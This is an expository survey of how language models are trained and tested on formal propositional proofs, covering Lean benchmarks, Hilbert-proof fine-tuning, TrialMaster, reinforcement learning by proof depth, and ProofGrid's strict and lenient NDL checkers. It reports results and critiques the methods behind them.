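Lean is a programming language and proof assistant often used to test models on mathematics. A small program, the kernel, checks every proof. A common benchmark is MiniF2F, a set of 488 problems, many from competitions, with versions for Lean and several other systems. To solve one in Lean, a model has to know the mathematics, Lean's syntax, the names of relevant results in Lean's library, and Lean's tactics, which are commands that can carry out thousands of small steps at once. A failure may therefore have little to do with reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou concede that a prompt can in principle describe any formal language, but Lean is too large for this to work well.

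Some of these drawbacks come from particular benchmarks, not from Lean itself. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generates Lean problems automatically. One kind asks for a proof that two expressions mixing arithmetic and Boolean operations on 32-bit numbers are always equal. A simple case is x+y = (x⊕y) + 2×(x∧y), where x⊕y adds the binary digits without carrying and x∧y marks the positions where a carry occurs. The researchers wrote their own library of the required identities and banned tactics that hand the problem to a SAT solver.

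These tasks offer an unlimited supply of provable problems and need little mathematics beyond the library, but they still require Lean. They also let researchers test single steps separately from whole proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, got 98.88% of the single steps right but failed to combine such steps into complete proofs.

### Earlier datasets

The first large synthetic tests of deduction in language models used simple English instead of symbols. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built RuleTaker by generating small sets of facts and rules, such as "Big people are rough", and asking whether a statement followed. Their program worked forwards to derive every consequence, which was practical because a problem had at most 16 facts and nine rules. It could therefore also identify statements that did not follow, whereas Xia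 and colleagues' backward generator produces only provable goals.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) extended these problems to require a proof as well as an answer. At depth 5, its model gave the right answer to 99.3% of questions and a correct proof for 86.4%. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched one on a stored list of all possible proofs, and some questions had more than 3,000 possible proofs. This marking method can't work for Hilbert proofs, because a valid proof may include irrelevant lines, and A1 alone supplies infinitely many of them.

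In PrOntoQA, models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, kept the language simple enough for a program to translate the reasoning into a symbolic proof. They found that the individual steps of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two early OpenAI models, were usually valid, but that the models explored the options poorly when several valid steps were available. FLD (Morishita et al., 2023) covers a wider range of logical rules and deeper proofs.

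The table compares these datasets with Rosetta-PL, which Baek, Esua-Mensah and colleagues (2025) presented as a test of propositional logic. The FLD entries and the PrOntoQA depth come from a survey by Arkoudas and Batzoglou.

| Dataset | Input | Required output | Greatest depth | Is the reasoning checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker (2020) | facts and rules in simple English | true or false | 5 | no |
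| ProofWriter (2020) | facts and rules in simple English | answer and proof tree | 5 | yes, against stored proofs |
| PrOntoQA (2022) | facts and rules in simple English | explanation in sentences | 5 | yes, after translation into symbols |
| FLD (2023) | facts and rules in simple English | proof tree | 8 | yes |
| Rosetta-PL (2025) | mathematical statements in an invented notation | true or false | not stated | no |

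The four English datasets are now mainly of historical interest. Arkoudas and Batzoglou rate all of them as highly saturated, meaning that most models score too well on them to be usefully compared.

Rosetta-PL tests models on mathematical statements rather than the propositional logic its name suggests. Baek and colleagues took statements from Lean Workbook, a collection of mathematical problems, and rewrote them in invented symbols. Their sample item is an algebraic identity about three natural numbers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o judged 97.56% of new statements correctly in the more orderly of two invented notations. But those statements came from MiniF2F, which consists of theorems to prove. If the researchers did not add false statements, a model could score close to 100% by always answering "true".

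### What makes a proof difficult?

Depth, the number of successive inferences between the premises and the goal, is the most common measure of difficulty. It reflects how far ahead a model has to plan, but it depends on the proof system. Proving p→p takes two successive uses of modus ponens in the Hilbert system and a single inference in natural deduction. In Lean, one tactic can perform thousands of inferences. Depth also depends on which proof is measured. RuleTaker uses the shallowest proof, while Xia and colleagues use the one their generator built, which may not be the easiest.

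Their depth figures also appear to count lines. The example they label depth 7 has seven lines, but two of these only repeat earlier results, and the proof uses modus ponens twice. Their depth-4 example uses it once. Each further use seems to add three lines, so the nine depths they test, from 4 to 28, probably correspond to one to nine uses of modus ponens.

Width is closer to a measure of clerical work. A wide formula requires the model to copy long expressions and keep track of brackets, but its proof can have the same structure as the proof of a narrow one. For example, the transformed transitivity proof has the same seven steps as the original, although its fourth line contains twelve occurrences of atoms instead of seven.

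Arkoudas and Batzoglou regard the number of atoms as a core indicator of difficulty, because each additional atom doubles the number of truth assignments. But a problem with many atoms can still be easy. Suppose the premises are p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on to p₂₉→p₃₀, and the goal is p₃₀. The truth table has more than a billion rows, but the proof takes only 29 uses of modus ponens.

A longer proof gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each line right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 93% of seven-line proofs but only 37% of hundred-line proofs. Length is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to find, though, because a long proof may be routine and a short one may depend on an unlikely choice of axiom instance.

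Larger problems can be easier. Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025), in *FOL-TRACES*, gave random formulas a single score for size, nesting and number of variables. A small model trained to judge such formulas true or false was right about 76% of new formulas in the lowest-scoring group and 92% in the highest. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear trend for QwQ-32B on another set of Lean problems, which ask whether a simple computing machine ever stops. It solved 26 of 50 problems about machines with one state and 25 of 50 about machines with four. However, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek built for formal proofs, got worse as the machines grew.

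Another approach is to infer difficulty from results. For some tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou fit a statistical model that places language models and problems on one scale, so that a language model has an even chance of solving a problem at its own level. This requires no theory of what makes a proof hard, but each estimate rests on only 24 results, one per language model, and is available only after the language models have attempted the problem.

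## Can a model learn to write proofs from synthetic examples?

Neural networks were helping with propositional proofs several years before language models wrote them. In *Towards Proof Synthesis Guided by Neural Machine Translation for Intuitionistic Propositional Logic*, Sekiyama, Imanishi and Suenaga (2017) trained a network to translate a formula into its proof. They worked in intuitionistic logic, a stricter relative of Boolean logic in which "A or B" is provable without premises only if A is provable or B is provable, so p∨¬p is not a theorem. The network's output tended to be close to a correct proof, but a nearly correct proof is still invalid, so they proposed using the output to guide a search program.

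Sekiyama and Suenaga next trained a network to suggest single proof steps. It received a formula, a gap in an unfinished proof and some context, and estimated how likely each inference rule was to belong in the gap. In *Automated proof synthesis for propositional logic with deep neural networks* (2018), they reported that the network was 96.79% accurate, but did not claim that the prover they built around it outperformed existing ones.

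In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) instead used a language model, GPT-f, trained mainly on Metamath's library of about 38,000 proofs. Among other theorems, GPT-f proved in 13 steps that p→(q∨r) is equivalent to (p→q)∨(p→r). The proof gets from the first formula to the second by cases. If p is false, then p→q is true whatever q is, and if q or r is true, then A1 gives p→q or p→r. This direction has no intuitionistic proof.

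Polu and Sutskever chose that proof as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often GPT-f succeeded on Boolean theorems. On a held-out test set drawn from the whole library, GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. The model had a lot of help from a checker, which threw out invalid steps, and a search program, which decided which goal to try next. The model proposed 32 possible steps for each open goal and had 32 attempts at each theorem in the final test.

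Synthetic examples made up only about 1% of GPT-f's training data and covered arithmetic and algebra, not logic, but they were very effective. A version with 700 million parameters trained without them proved 12% of test sums with nine-digit numbers, while a version trained on 100 generated proofs of sums proved 76%.

### Fine-tuning on Hilbert proofs

Xia and colleagues trained models to write a whole Hilbert proof in one go, without a search program. The checker runs only on the finished proof. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The largest training set had 9,000 generated proofs, split equally among depths 7, 10 and 13.

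The table gives the percentage of valid proofs at the three training depths. Template Transformation replaces the atoms in training proofs with random formulas.

| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned without Template Transformation | 52 | 30 | 2 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned with Template Transformation | 54 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned without Template Transformation | 78 | 40 | 28 |
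| Llama 8B, fine-tuned with Template Transformation | 98 | 66 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot prompting | 67 | 48 | 26 |
| Llama 1B and 8B, few-shot prompting | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Each depth has 50 test problems, so 98% means 49 valid proofs. At depth 13, the larger model solved three more problems than GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for 16 successes out of 50 runs from about 21% to 46%. The real uncertainty is greater because the problems are related. Xia and colleagues took them from a few proof trees and made shallower problems from deeper ones by turning a derived formula into a premise.

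The comparison with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, doesn't show that the smaller model reasons better. Llama had thousands of training examples, while GPT-4o had between one and nine in its prompt (the table gives its average over these conditions). The sample prompt doesn't explain the notation, and it forbids any text besides the proof, so GPT-4o couldn't work anything out before writing the first line. It also includes the warning that "100 grandmothers will die" if the proof is wrong. GPT-4o's 67% at depth 7 is quite good given this prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same proofs would make the comparison fairer. Still, the experiment shows that 9,000 examples can teach an 8-billion-parameter model a task that it couldn't learn at all from nine.

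Template Transformation raised the larger model's score by 20 points at depth 7 and 26 at depth 10, but by only 4 at depth 13. The smaller model never gained more than 2 points in these tests. Xia and colleagues also tested wider formulas at depth 7, with 100 problems at each of four widths. Template Transformation helped both models a great deal on these problems, and the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on the two widest sets. The method therefore seems to teach a model to handle wider formulas more than to plan longer proofs.

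Accuracy on wide formulas rose as the researchers transformed more of the training problems, up to about 70%, then fell sharply, perhaps because the models no longer saw enough simple examples. When the researchers used training sets of only 1,500 or 4,500 proofs, the larger model made better use of them, especially on deeper proofs.

### The drop in accuracy with depth

The training proofs went up to depth 13, and the tests went up to depth 28. The larger model kept what Xia and colleagues call reasonable accuracy up to depth 13, while the smaller model's accuracy fell more sharply after depth 10. The researchers point to two reasons for the decline, the worst-case hardness of Boolean reasoning and the known weakness of language models on problems deeper than those they trained on.

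That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also drops sharply within the training range. A third of the training proofs had depth 13, yet the larger model failed on two thirds of the test problems at that depth. If depth counts lines, as the examples suggest, a constant error rate per line doesn't explain the drop either. A model that completes 98% of seven-line proofs makes a mistake on about 0.3% of lines. At that rate it would complete 96% of 13-line proofs, but the larger model completed only 32%.

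Each line must therefore be much harder to get right in a deeper problem. Long formulas are a plausible reason. The deeper the problem, the more formulas the generator can put in front of the goal, and a single premise may contain most of the others. Recording where each failed proof first went wrong would help test this, but Xia and colleagues report only the share of valid proofs.

Xia and colleagues became more cautious about their results between the April 2025 version of their paper and the one for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year. The first abstract reported "strong reasoning capabilities for assertions with short proofs". In the later one, which fits the numbers better, they wrote that their training "significantly improves reasoning ability" but that accuracy "declines sharply" as proofs become more complex, and they called for "fresh approaches". They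 also dropped a sentence saying that Template Transformation improves accuracy even for smaller models. That is true for wide formulas, but hardly at all for the results in the table.

### Learning from failed attempts

A model trained only on correct proofs gets no examples of how to recover from a dead end. In *Learn from Failure*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore included dead ends in their model's training data. They generated 200,000 theorems of intuitionistic propositional logic, each with 16 connectives, and used a conventional search program to prove them and record the dead ends it reached. To prove p→(p∨q), for example, the program might assume p, try to prove q, get stuck, then go back and prove p instead.

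The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 110,000 of these theorems to create TrialMaster. At each turn, TrialMaster receives the whole history of the attempt and writes either a Lean tactic or an instruction to return to an earlier state. Lean runs the tactic and supplies the new state, so the model doesn't have to compute the resulting formulas. A tactic that causes a Lean error ends the attempt.

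TrialMaster proved all 1,000 test theorems whose proofs were about as long as those in its training set. The table shows how it and several variants did on another 1,000 theorems, whose proofs were longer than any in the training set.

| Training data | Search method | Theorems proved | Calls to Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct steps only | one tactic per state, no going back | 59.3% | not given |
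| correct steps and instructions to go back | model decides when to go back | 75.6% | 13,600 |
| correct steps, failed steps and instructions to go back (TrialMaster) | model decides when to go back | 88.7% | about 18,000 |
| the same, with longer records of failure | model decides when to go back | 72.4% | not given |
| correct steps only | separate program tries up to 10 tactics per state | 88.4% | 31,101 |

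The weaker model scored 59.3%, against 88.7% for TrialMaster, largely because it couldn't try other tactics after reaching a dead end. When a separate program let it do so, it did almost as well as TrialMaster. The main benefit of training on failures was therefore efficiency, since the separate program needed 72% more calls to Lean. An and colleagues suggest that the failures also have to be fairly short, because long records of failed search lower the quality of the training data.

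TrialMaster did far better on longer proofs than the Hilbert models. But it was trained on twelve times as many theorems and used a different proof system, with Lean keeping track of the formulas, so the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### Rewarding correct answers

A model can also learn from its own attempts instead of written proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how much more training a model needs as proofs get deeper.

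Each problem lists facts and rules about people with invented properties, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", and then gives four possible conclusions, exactly one of which follows. Training rewards the model for choosing that conclusion and doesn't check its reasoning, but the task makes guessing from surface cues difficult. To create the three wrong conclusions, the researchers built a complete proof of each and then removed or altered one of the facts or rules it needed.

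Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained until it answered 90% of new problems correctly. The number of training steps this took, T, was proportional to D^γ, where D is the depth. The exponent γ depended on which logical words the problems used. The last column of the table shows 2^γ, the factor by which the number of training steps grows when the depth doubles.

| Logical words allowed | γ | Training needed for twice the depth |
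|---|---|---|
| if–then | 1.05 | 2.1 times as much |
| if–then, and | 1.67 | 3.2 times as much |
| if–then, and, not | 1.77 | 3.4 times as much |
| if–then, and, not, or | 2.11 | 4.3 times as much |
| if–then, and, not, or, for all | 2.60 | 6.1 times as much |

The first four rows cover propositional logic, and "for all" goes beyond it. The model reached depth 96 after 80 training steps when problems used only "if–then", but took 145 steps to reach depth 14 when they also used "and", "not" and "or". Problems containing "or" require the model to follow several possibilities and either rule some out or show that they lead to the same conclusion. None of the problems requires proof by contradiction.

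The growth is much slower than exponential, which is encouraging, but the curves cover a limited range of depths, and most points come from a single training run. The choice and order of training problems also matter. For problems with only "if–then" and "and", γ was 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest problems, 1.70 when it trained on a random mixture of depths, and 1.33 when it started with shallow problems and moved to deeper ones as its accuracy improved.

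The trained models could solve problems deeper than those in training, but not arbitrarily deep ones. In the richest logic, models trained on problems up to depths 12 and 14 did no better than guessing on problems about three times as deep.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came with sound reasoning. They took a model trained to depth 8 in the richest logic and extracted the plain statements from 1,768 of its correct responses, about 50 per response. A theorem prover confirmed that 94.6% of the statements followed from the given facts. In 89.4% of the responses, the earlier statements entailed the final answer. This is a good result for a model that was never rewarded for sound reasoning. But at that error rate, an average response contains two or three statements that don't follow, and a proof checker would reject a formal proof for a single one, even if the conclusion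 didn't depend on it.

### Learning without any examples

In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) gave a small network only modus ponens, A1, A2 and a schema for negation, (¬A→¬B)→(B→A), which makes the system complete. They gave it no proofs or problems.

The network builds its proofs on a stack of formulas. At each step, it either puts an axiom schema on top or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. A program finds the substitution that lets modus ponens apply and replaces the two formulas with the result, so the network never writes out a formula. To prove A→A, the network puts A1, A1 and A2 on the stack and applies modus ponens twice. The first application combines A2 with the upper copy of A1 to give (A→B)→(A→A). The second sets B to C→A, which makes A→B an instance of A1, and leaves A→A.

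The network starts with random steps. Whenever a single formula is left on the stack, the steps so far prove that formula and become a training example, even if the formula wasn't the goal. The researchers turn some of these theorems into lemmas, which the network can put on the stack just like axioms. They choose general theorems that the network has trouble proving again. An attempt can have at most seven steps, so longer proofs are possible only with lemmas. After six rounds, the network had found tens of thousands of theorems, and the researchers had kept 38 as lemmas.

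The discoveries included nine of 30 textbook problems (30%). GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting and with one attempt per problem, proved seven (about 23%). Ota and colleagues don't claim that their method is generally better, and a difference of two problems wouldn't support that claim. The network also had more than a million attempts at finding theorems, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is no longer among the strongest models.

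One problem GPT-5 failed was (A→B)→((B→C)→(A→C)), a form of transitivity. It succeeded when the researchers put the lemmas in its prompt, but one of these was (A→B)→((C→A)→(C→B)), the same theorem with its two conditions in the opposite order. The lemmas may therefore have helped largely because they were so similar to the problems. It is still striking that the network found a form of transitivity, Metamath's most cited result, and that the method selected it as a lemma.

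### Does practice on proofs improve other reasoning?

If proofs teach a model to reason, practice on them should also help it with other problems. Xia and colleagues report that the FLD team found signs of this in 2023 and 2024 when it trained language models on generated Boolean proofs translated into English.

In 2025, Marchiafava, Sen and Moua reached the opposite conclusion in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*. They used a conventional theorem prover to generate 10,000 proofs by contradiction, translated these into English and fine-tuned two Qwen2 models on the translations. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

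| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 1.5B before | 1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.06 | 78.09 | 43.29 | 22.37 |
| MMLU-Redux (questions from 57 subjects) | 67.53 | 66.99 | 41.11 | 38.52 |
| CRUXEval (inputs and outputs of short programs) | 37.88 | 36.88 | 9.88 | 11.25 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the smaller model's score in school mathematics dropped by almost half. Marchiafava and colleagues conclude that getting better at propositional proofs does not improve reasoning in general. But they give no score for the proofs themselves, so it's unclear whether the models got better at them.

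Wang and colleagues offer a better test, because they trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on the same problems in two ways. When it imitated 100,000 correct proofs, it solved 97.3% of new problems of this kind, but its average on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science fell from 49.4% to 24.1%. When it was trained instead by reinforcement learning, with about the same amount of training, it solved 90.3% of the logic problems and its benchmark average rose to 55.7%. The average didn't rise when the researchers gave rewards at random or only for using the right answer format, so the improvement depended on solving the problems.

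The harm therefore came from the training method rather than the subject. Wang and colleagues attribute it to specialisation and forgetting. The style of the proofs may also have contributed. The model that learned by imitation made fewer than seven statements per response, compared with about 50 after reinforcement learning. A habit of writing short, finished proofs is unhelpful on problems that require exploration. However, the FLD team also used written proofs, so imitation doesn't always do harm. Differences in the fine-tuning method, the amount of training and the mix of data could all matter.

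Training on problems that used "for all" transferred best, with an average of up to 60.1%. Among the propositional sets, "if–then" alone brought the average to 52.0% at most, and adding "and", "not" and "or" brought it to 56.2%. Training on SAT problems, also by reinforcement learning, reached 54.2%. So Boolean problems can improve other reasoning, but the simplest ones, which are closest to Hilbert proofs with implication as the only connective, help least.

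### Rules or patterns of limited length?

Modus ponens applies to formulas of any size, as many times as a proof requires. Someone who has learned it will make occasional slips but won't suddenly start failing after the third application. None of the trained models meets this standard, although they have clearly learned more than a collection of fixed proofs. The larger Llama model wrote 49 valid proofs out of 50 at depth 7 with formulas it had never seen in training, so it must have learned something about the form of a step that doesn't depend on particular letters.

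This could still be something simpler than modus ponens, such as removing the formulas in front of the goal in a long premise. A model that learned to do this reliably with two formulas, less reliably with three and not at all with four would get scores much like those in the table. The scores are also little evidence of how well a model can choose instances of A1 and A2, because the test problems rarely require it.

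The models that Wang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning seem to have learned a general procedure that they can't carry out reliably over many steps. They solved problems deeper than those they were trained on, which a pattern that works only at the trained lengths wouldn't allow, and training on deeper problems extended their range. But they failed at three times the training depth, where a fully learned rule would still work.

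An experiment could test separately whether the Hilbert models know the rule and whether they can copy the formulas. The model would choose which two lines to combine, and the checker would write the result, much as Lean does for TrialMaster and the stack program does for Ota and colleagues' network. If the larger Llama model's accuracy at depth 13 then rose to almost 98%, its main problem would be copying. If it stayed near 32%, the model would not have learned to continue a proof beyond the first few steps.

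## How well do general-purpose models write short natural-deduction proofs?

TrialMaster and the Llama models were trained on thousands of proofs in one system. In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested general-purpose models without such training. They gave the models a few pages describing the natural-deduction language NDL, which had hardly ever appeared in the models' training data, along with some solved examples, and asked for proofs. A model can fail by not working out why the goal follows, or by working it out but breaking NDL's rules when writing the proof. The scores differ greatly depending on whether notation errors count as failures.

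### How NDL works

Each step of an NDL proof either applies one of 24 rules or opens a block with a temporary assumption. The table shows a proof of B∨C from the premises A∨B (premise-1) and A→C (premise-2), written with the usual logical symbols instead of NDL's keyboard characters. The last column lists the formulas available after each line, besides the two premises.

| Line | Proof | Also available afterwards |
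|---|---|---|
| 1 | assume A { | A |
| 2 | C BY mp on premise-2, A; | A, C |
| 3 | (B∨C) BY right-either on B, C | A, C, B∨C |
| 4 | }; | A→(B∨C) |
| 5 | assume B { | A→(B∨C), B |
| 6 | (B∨C) BY left-either on B, C | A→(B∨C), B, B∨C |
| 7 | }; | A→(B∨C), B→(B∨C) |
| 8 | (B∨C) BY cases on premise-1, A→(B∨C), B→(B∨C) | A→(B∨C), B→(B∨C), B∨C |

The word BY separates the intended formula from the rule that should produce it. Line 2 uses modus ponens, which NDL abbreviates to "mp". Right-either and left-either both produce B∨C, but right-either needs C to be available and left-either needs B. The brace on line 4 closes the first block and discharges A, which leaves only the implication A→(B∨C). Line 8 uses proof by cases, since A or B is true and B∨C follows from either.

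Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the formulas available at a given point the assumption base, and the checker verifies a proof mostly by looking formulas up in it. If line 6 used right-either, the checker would reject the proof, because C left the assumption base when the first block ended. A step also fails if the formula before BY differs from the one the rule produces, even if the two are equivalent. A few rules need nothing from the assumption base. For example, ex-middle produces D∨¬D for any formula D.

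### Four hundred small problems

ProofGrid's basic writing task, PL1-PW, has 400 problems. Half have one to four premises. The other half originally had premises too, but the researchers moved them into the goal, turning premises p₁ to pₙ and a goal q into the single formula (p₁∧…∧pₙ)→q. This doesn't change the logic, but the model now has to assume a long conjunction and take it apart before it can begin. In the 2025 version of their study, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that this change made even the best models perform worse, especially on larger problems.

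The problems are small. The median problem has three atoms, and none has more than seven. For half of the problems, the shortest correct proof that any model wrote had at most 19 lines, and for 90% it had at most 36. Every problem was solved by at least one model.

Every model had to return a proof and an English description of its strategy. Each had a single call and no tools, but other settings differed. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 ran without the extended thinking that the later Claude models used. The researchers also repeated calls that produced malformed replies, often three or more times for the models that had the most trouble, and this probably helped those models a little.

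### A sound argument in faulty NDL

One of the problems without premises has the goal (X∧Y∧E∧B) → ((B∨C)∧(B→(F∧¬A))), where X stands for (A→¬(E∨¬C))∨(¬B∧(C∨E)) and Y stands for (E∧¬E)∨(B→F). It looks forbidding but has a straightforward proof:

1. Assume X, Y, E and B. Then B∨C follows from B.
2. E∧¬E is impossible, so Y gives B→F, and B then gives F.
3. Suppose A is true. If the left half of X holds, it gives ¬(E∨¬C), which contradicts E. If the right half holds, it gives ¬B, which contradicts B. So A is false.
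4. F and ¬A both hold, which gives B→(F∧¬A).

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, described essentially this argument in English, but its NDL proof went wrong almost immediately, when it split the long conjunction. According to the prompt, "and" groups to the right, so P∧Q∧R means P∧(Q∧R). The rule left-and, which extracts the left part of a conjunction, therefore gives P. Gemini wrote P∧Q instead, as if the formula were (P∧Q)∧R, and the checker rejected the proof.

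Arkoudas and Batzoglou thought it misleading to score this as a failure of reasoning, so they built a second, more lenient checker, which they call instrumented. It first repairs punctuation by adding missing braces, adding or removing semicolons, and turning square brackets into round ones. Then it checks the proof step by step, allowing many small mistakes in the use of rules. It treats A and ¬¬A as the same formula, ignores the order of the two parts in A∧B and A∨B, and accepts left-and for right-and or left-either for right-either. It stops at the first serious error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available formulas or an attempt to split a disjunction as if it were a conjunction.

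Even with these allowances, a proof that passes the lenient checker is a valid argument, though not necessarily one written in NDL. A conjunction entails both of its parts, for example, whichever rule the model names. On very easy problems, however, the allowances can remove most of the task. If a problem asked for B∧A from A∧B, a checker that ignores the order of the parts would leave nothing to prove. Few problems are that simple, but at least one in twenty had a correct one-line proof.

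The lenient checker is also harder to trust than the strict one. A strict NDL checker needs only a few pages of code, while the lenient one has to infer what a model meant and can get this wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give an example in which it wrongly rejected a proof by DeepSeek's reasoning model. The model was proving q from p₁∨p₂. It derived q from p₁ and a contradiction from p₂, which is enough because anything follows from a contradiction. The checker rejected this because the cases rule requires both cases to end in the same formula.

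### Scores with and without repairs

The table gives the results for nine of the 24 models. The second column shows when the researchers first ran each model on ProofGrid (the last runs were in March 2026). The final column covers the proofs that failed strict checking and shows what share of them passed after repairs, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | First run | Strict accuracy | Instrumented accuracy | Gain in points | Failed proofs rescued |
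|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 93% | 99% | 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 92% | 99% | 7 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 84% | 98% | 14 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 60% | 94% | 34 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62% | 92% | 30 | 79% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 53% | 80% | 27 | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | May 2025 | 21% | 60% | 39 | 49% |
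| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 33% | 46% | 13 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 10% | 15% | 5 | 6% |

Each score has a margin of error of up to five points, so Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are effectively tied. With lenient marking, the best models have essentially solved this task, though ProofGrid's other writing tasks are harder.

Models in the middle of the range gain the most from repairs because the gain depends on both how many proofs fail and how many of those contain only minor mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 has few failed proofs to repair. GPT-4o has many, but fixing the notation repairs only about one in seventeen, because the rest have deeper faults. DeepSeek R1 failed on 79% of the problems under strict checking, and about half of those failed proofs contained a valid argument.

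Lenient marking also changes the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 beats DeepSeek R1 by 12 points on strict accuracy but trails it by 14 on instrumented accuracy. Which of the two reasons better about Boolean logic therefore depends on how much weight is given to correct notation.

The 2025 version of the study helps show which repairs raised the scores, because its marking program repaired only punctuation and similar slips of syntax. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reported 62% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55% for o3 and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The first three scores are within two points of the strict ones in the table, so almost all of those models' later gain must come from overlooking misused rules. About half of R1's gain comes from repairing syntax. The comparison is rough, because the two versions may have used different runs as well as different repair programs.

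The repair counts show the same pattern. DeepSeek R1's 400 proofs needed 1,971 repairs to syntax and 313 to the use of rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's needed 176 and 291, and Claude Opus 4.5's needed only 12 and 29.

No PL1-PW scores for models released after March 2026 seem to be public. Newer results exist for other kinds of formal proof. For example, Epoch AI reports scores from the ProofBench leaderboard, but ProofBench requires Lean proofs in graduate-level mathematics and lets models use tools over many turns, so its scores are weak evidence of how reliably a model follows the rules of a small new language in one attempt. On PL1-PW, the top models have much room to improve only in strict accuracy.

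### Unfamiliar notation or ignored rules?

The models had practically no experience with NDL, which may explain the gap between the two scores. Even an excellent logician would make mistakes in the first few proofs in a new language. If inexperience is the cause, strict accuracy understates what the models can do, and practice would soon close the gap.

However, NDL is tiny, and the prompt explains all of it and includes examples. Its braces, semicolons and bracketed formulas also resemble the syntax of programming languages that are abundant in models' training data. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a test of reasoning on new problems begins with understanding the rules, so a model that can't follow a few plainly stated rules has already failed part of the test. They suspect that models treat left-and and right-and as interchangeable ways to extract something from a conjunction, not as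 operations with exact results.

Individual mistakes support both views. Gemini's misgrouped conjunction looks like a carryover from programming languages such as C and Java, which group "and" to the left. But DeepSeek R1 used left-and to derive C from A∧C, even though seeing that C is on the right requires no experience with NDL.

A mistake by GPT-5.2 is harder to classify. It had to derive A∧B from B↔A and B, which requires the implication B→A. The rule left-iff derives p→q from p↔q, and right-iff derives q→p. GPT-5.2 needed left-iff but used right-iff, which gives A→B. The names are arbitrary, so nobody could guess from them which rule is which, but the prompt defined both rules and showed right-iff in use.

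Claude Opus 4.5 wrote strictly correct proofs for 93% of the problems, so a model can evidently learn NDL from the prompt. This is the best evidence that unfamiliarity with NDL isn't enough to explain the weaker results. The gap also shrank quickly in successive OpenAI models, from 30 points for GPT-5 to 19 for GPT-5.1 and 14 for GPT-5.2. But the newer models may have been trained on the NDL proofs that the researchers published in 2025. GPT-5.2 also had a higher limit on the length of its working and answer than GPT-5, so part of its improvement may come from having more room to check its work.

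Some fairly simple experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- **Ask about one rule at a time.** If GPT-5.2 can say what right-iff gives for B↔A but still misuses the rule in proofs, it has understood the prompt and loses track of it while writing. If it can't, it never learned the rule.
- **Swap the definitions of left-and and right-and in the prompt.** A model that follows the prompt should adapt. A model that relies on the familiar meaning of the words will make many more mistakes.
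- **Give the model practice.** The researchers could add many more examples to the prompt, or return the checker's error message and allow a second attempt. If strict accuracy then rose close to instrumented accuracy, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not run these tests on PL1-PW, though they report that models often write a faulty inference in a proof and then reject it when they see it in isolation. The benchmark in Li's *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* uses an idea similar to the swapped definitions. It renames the identifiers in the Natural Number Game, a set of exercises in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic in Lean, so that models have to work from the definitions they receive instead of recognising familiar names.

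### Is lenient marking fair?

Strict marking separates models about as well as lenient marking in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results. They defend lenient marking on the grounds that strict checking would give many models very low scores and make them hard to tell apart. But pairs of models differ by an average of 34 points on instrumented accuracy and about 31 on strict accuracy. Strict marking separates the leading models better, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 scoring 93%, 84% and 78%, compared with 99%, 98% and 97% after repairs.

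Their other argument is stronger. A strict score alone doesn't show whether a model found no argument for the goal or found a complete one and misnamed a rule. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 both have a strict accuracy of 21%, but after repairs R1 rises to 60% and V3 only to 33%. The strict score is still the better guide for anyone who wants to pass a model's proofs straight to other software, because that software won't make the same repairs.

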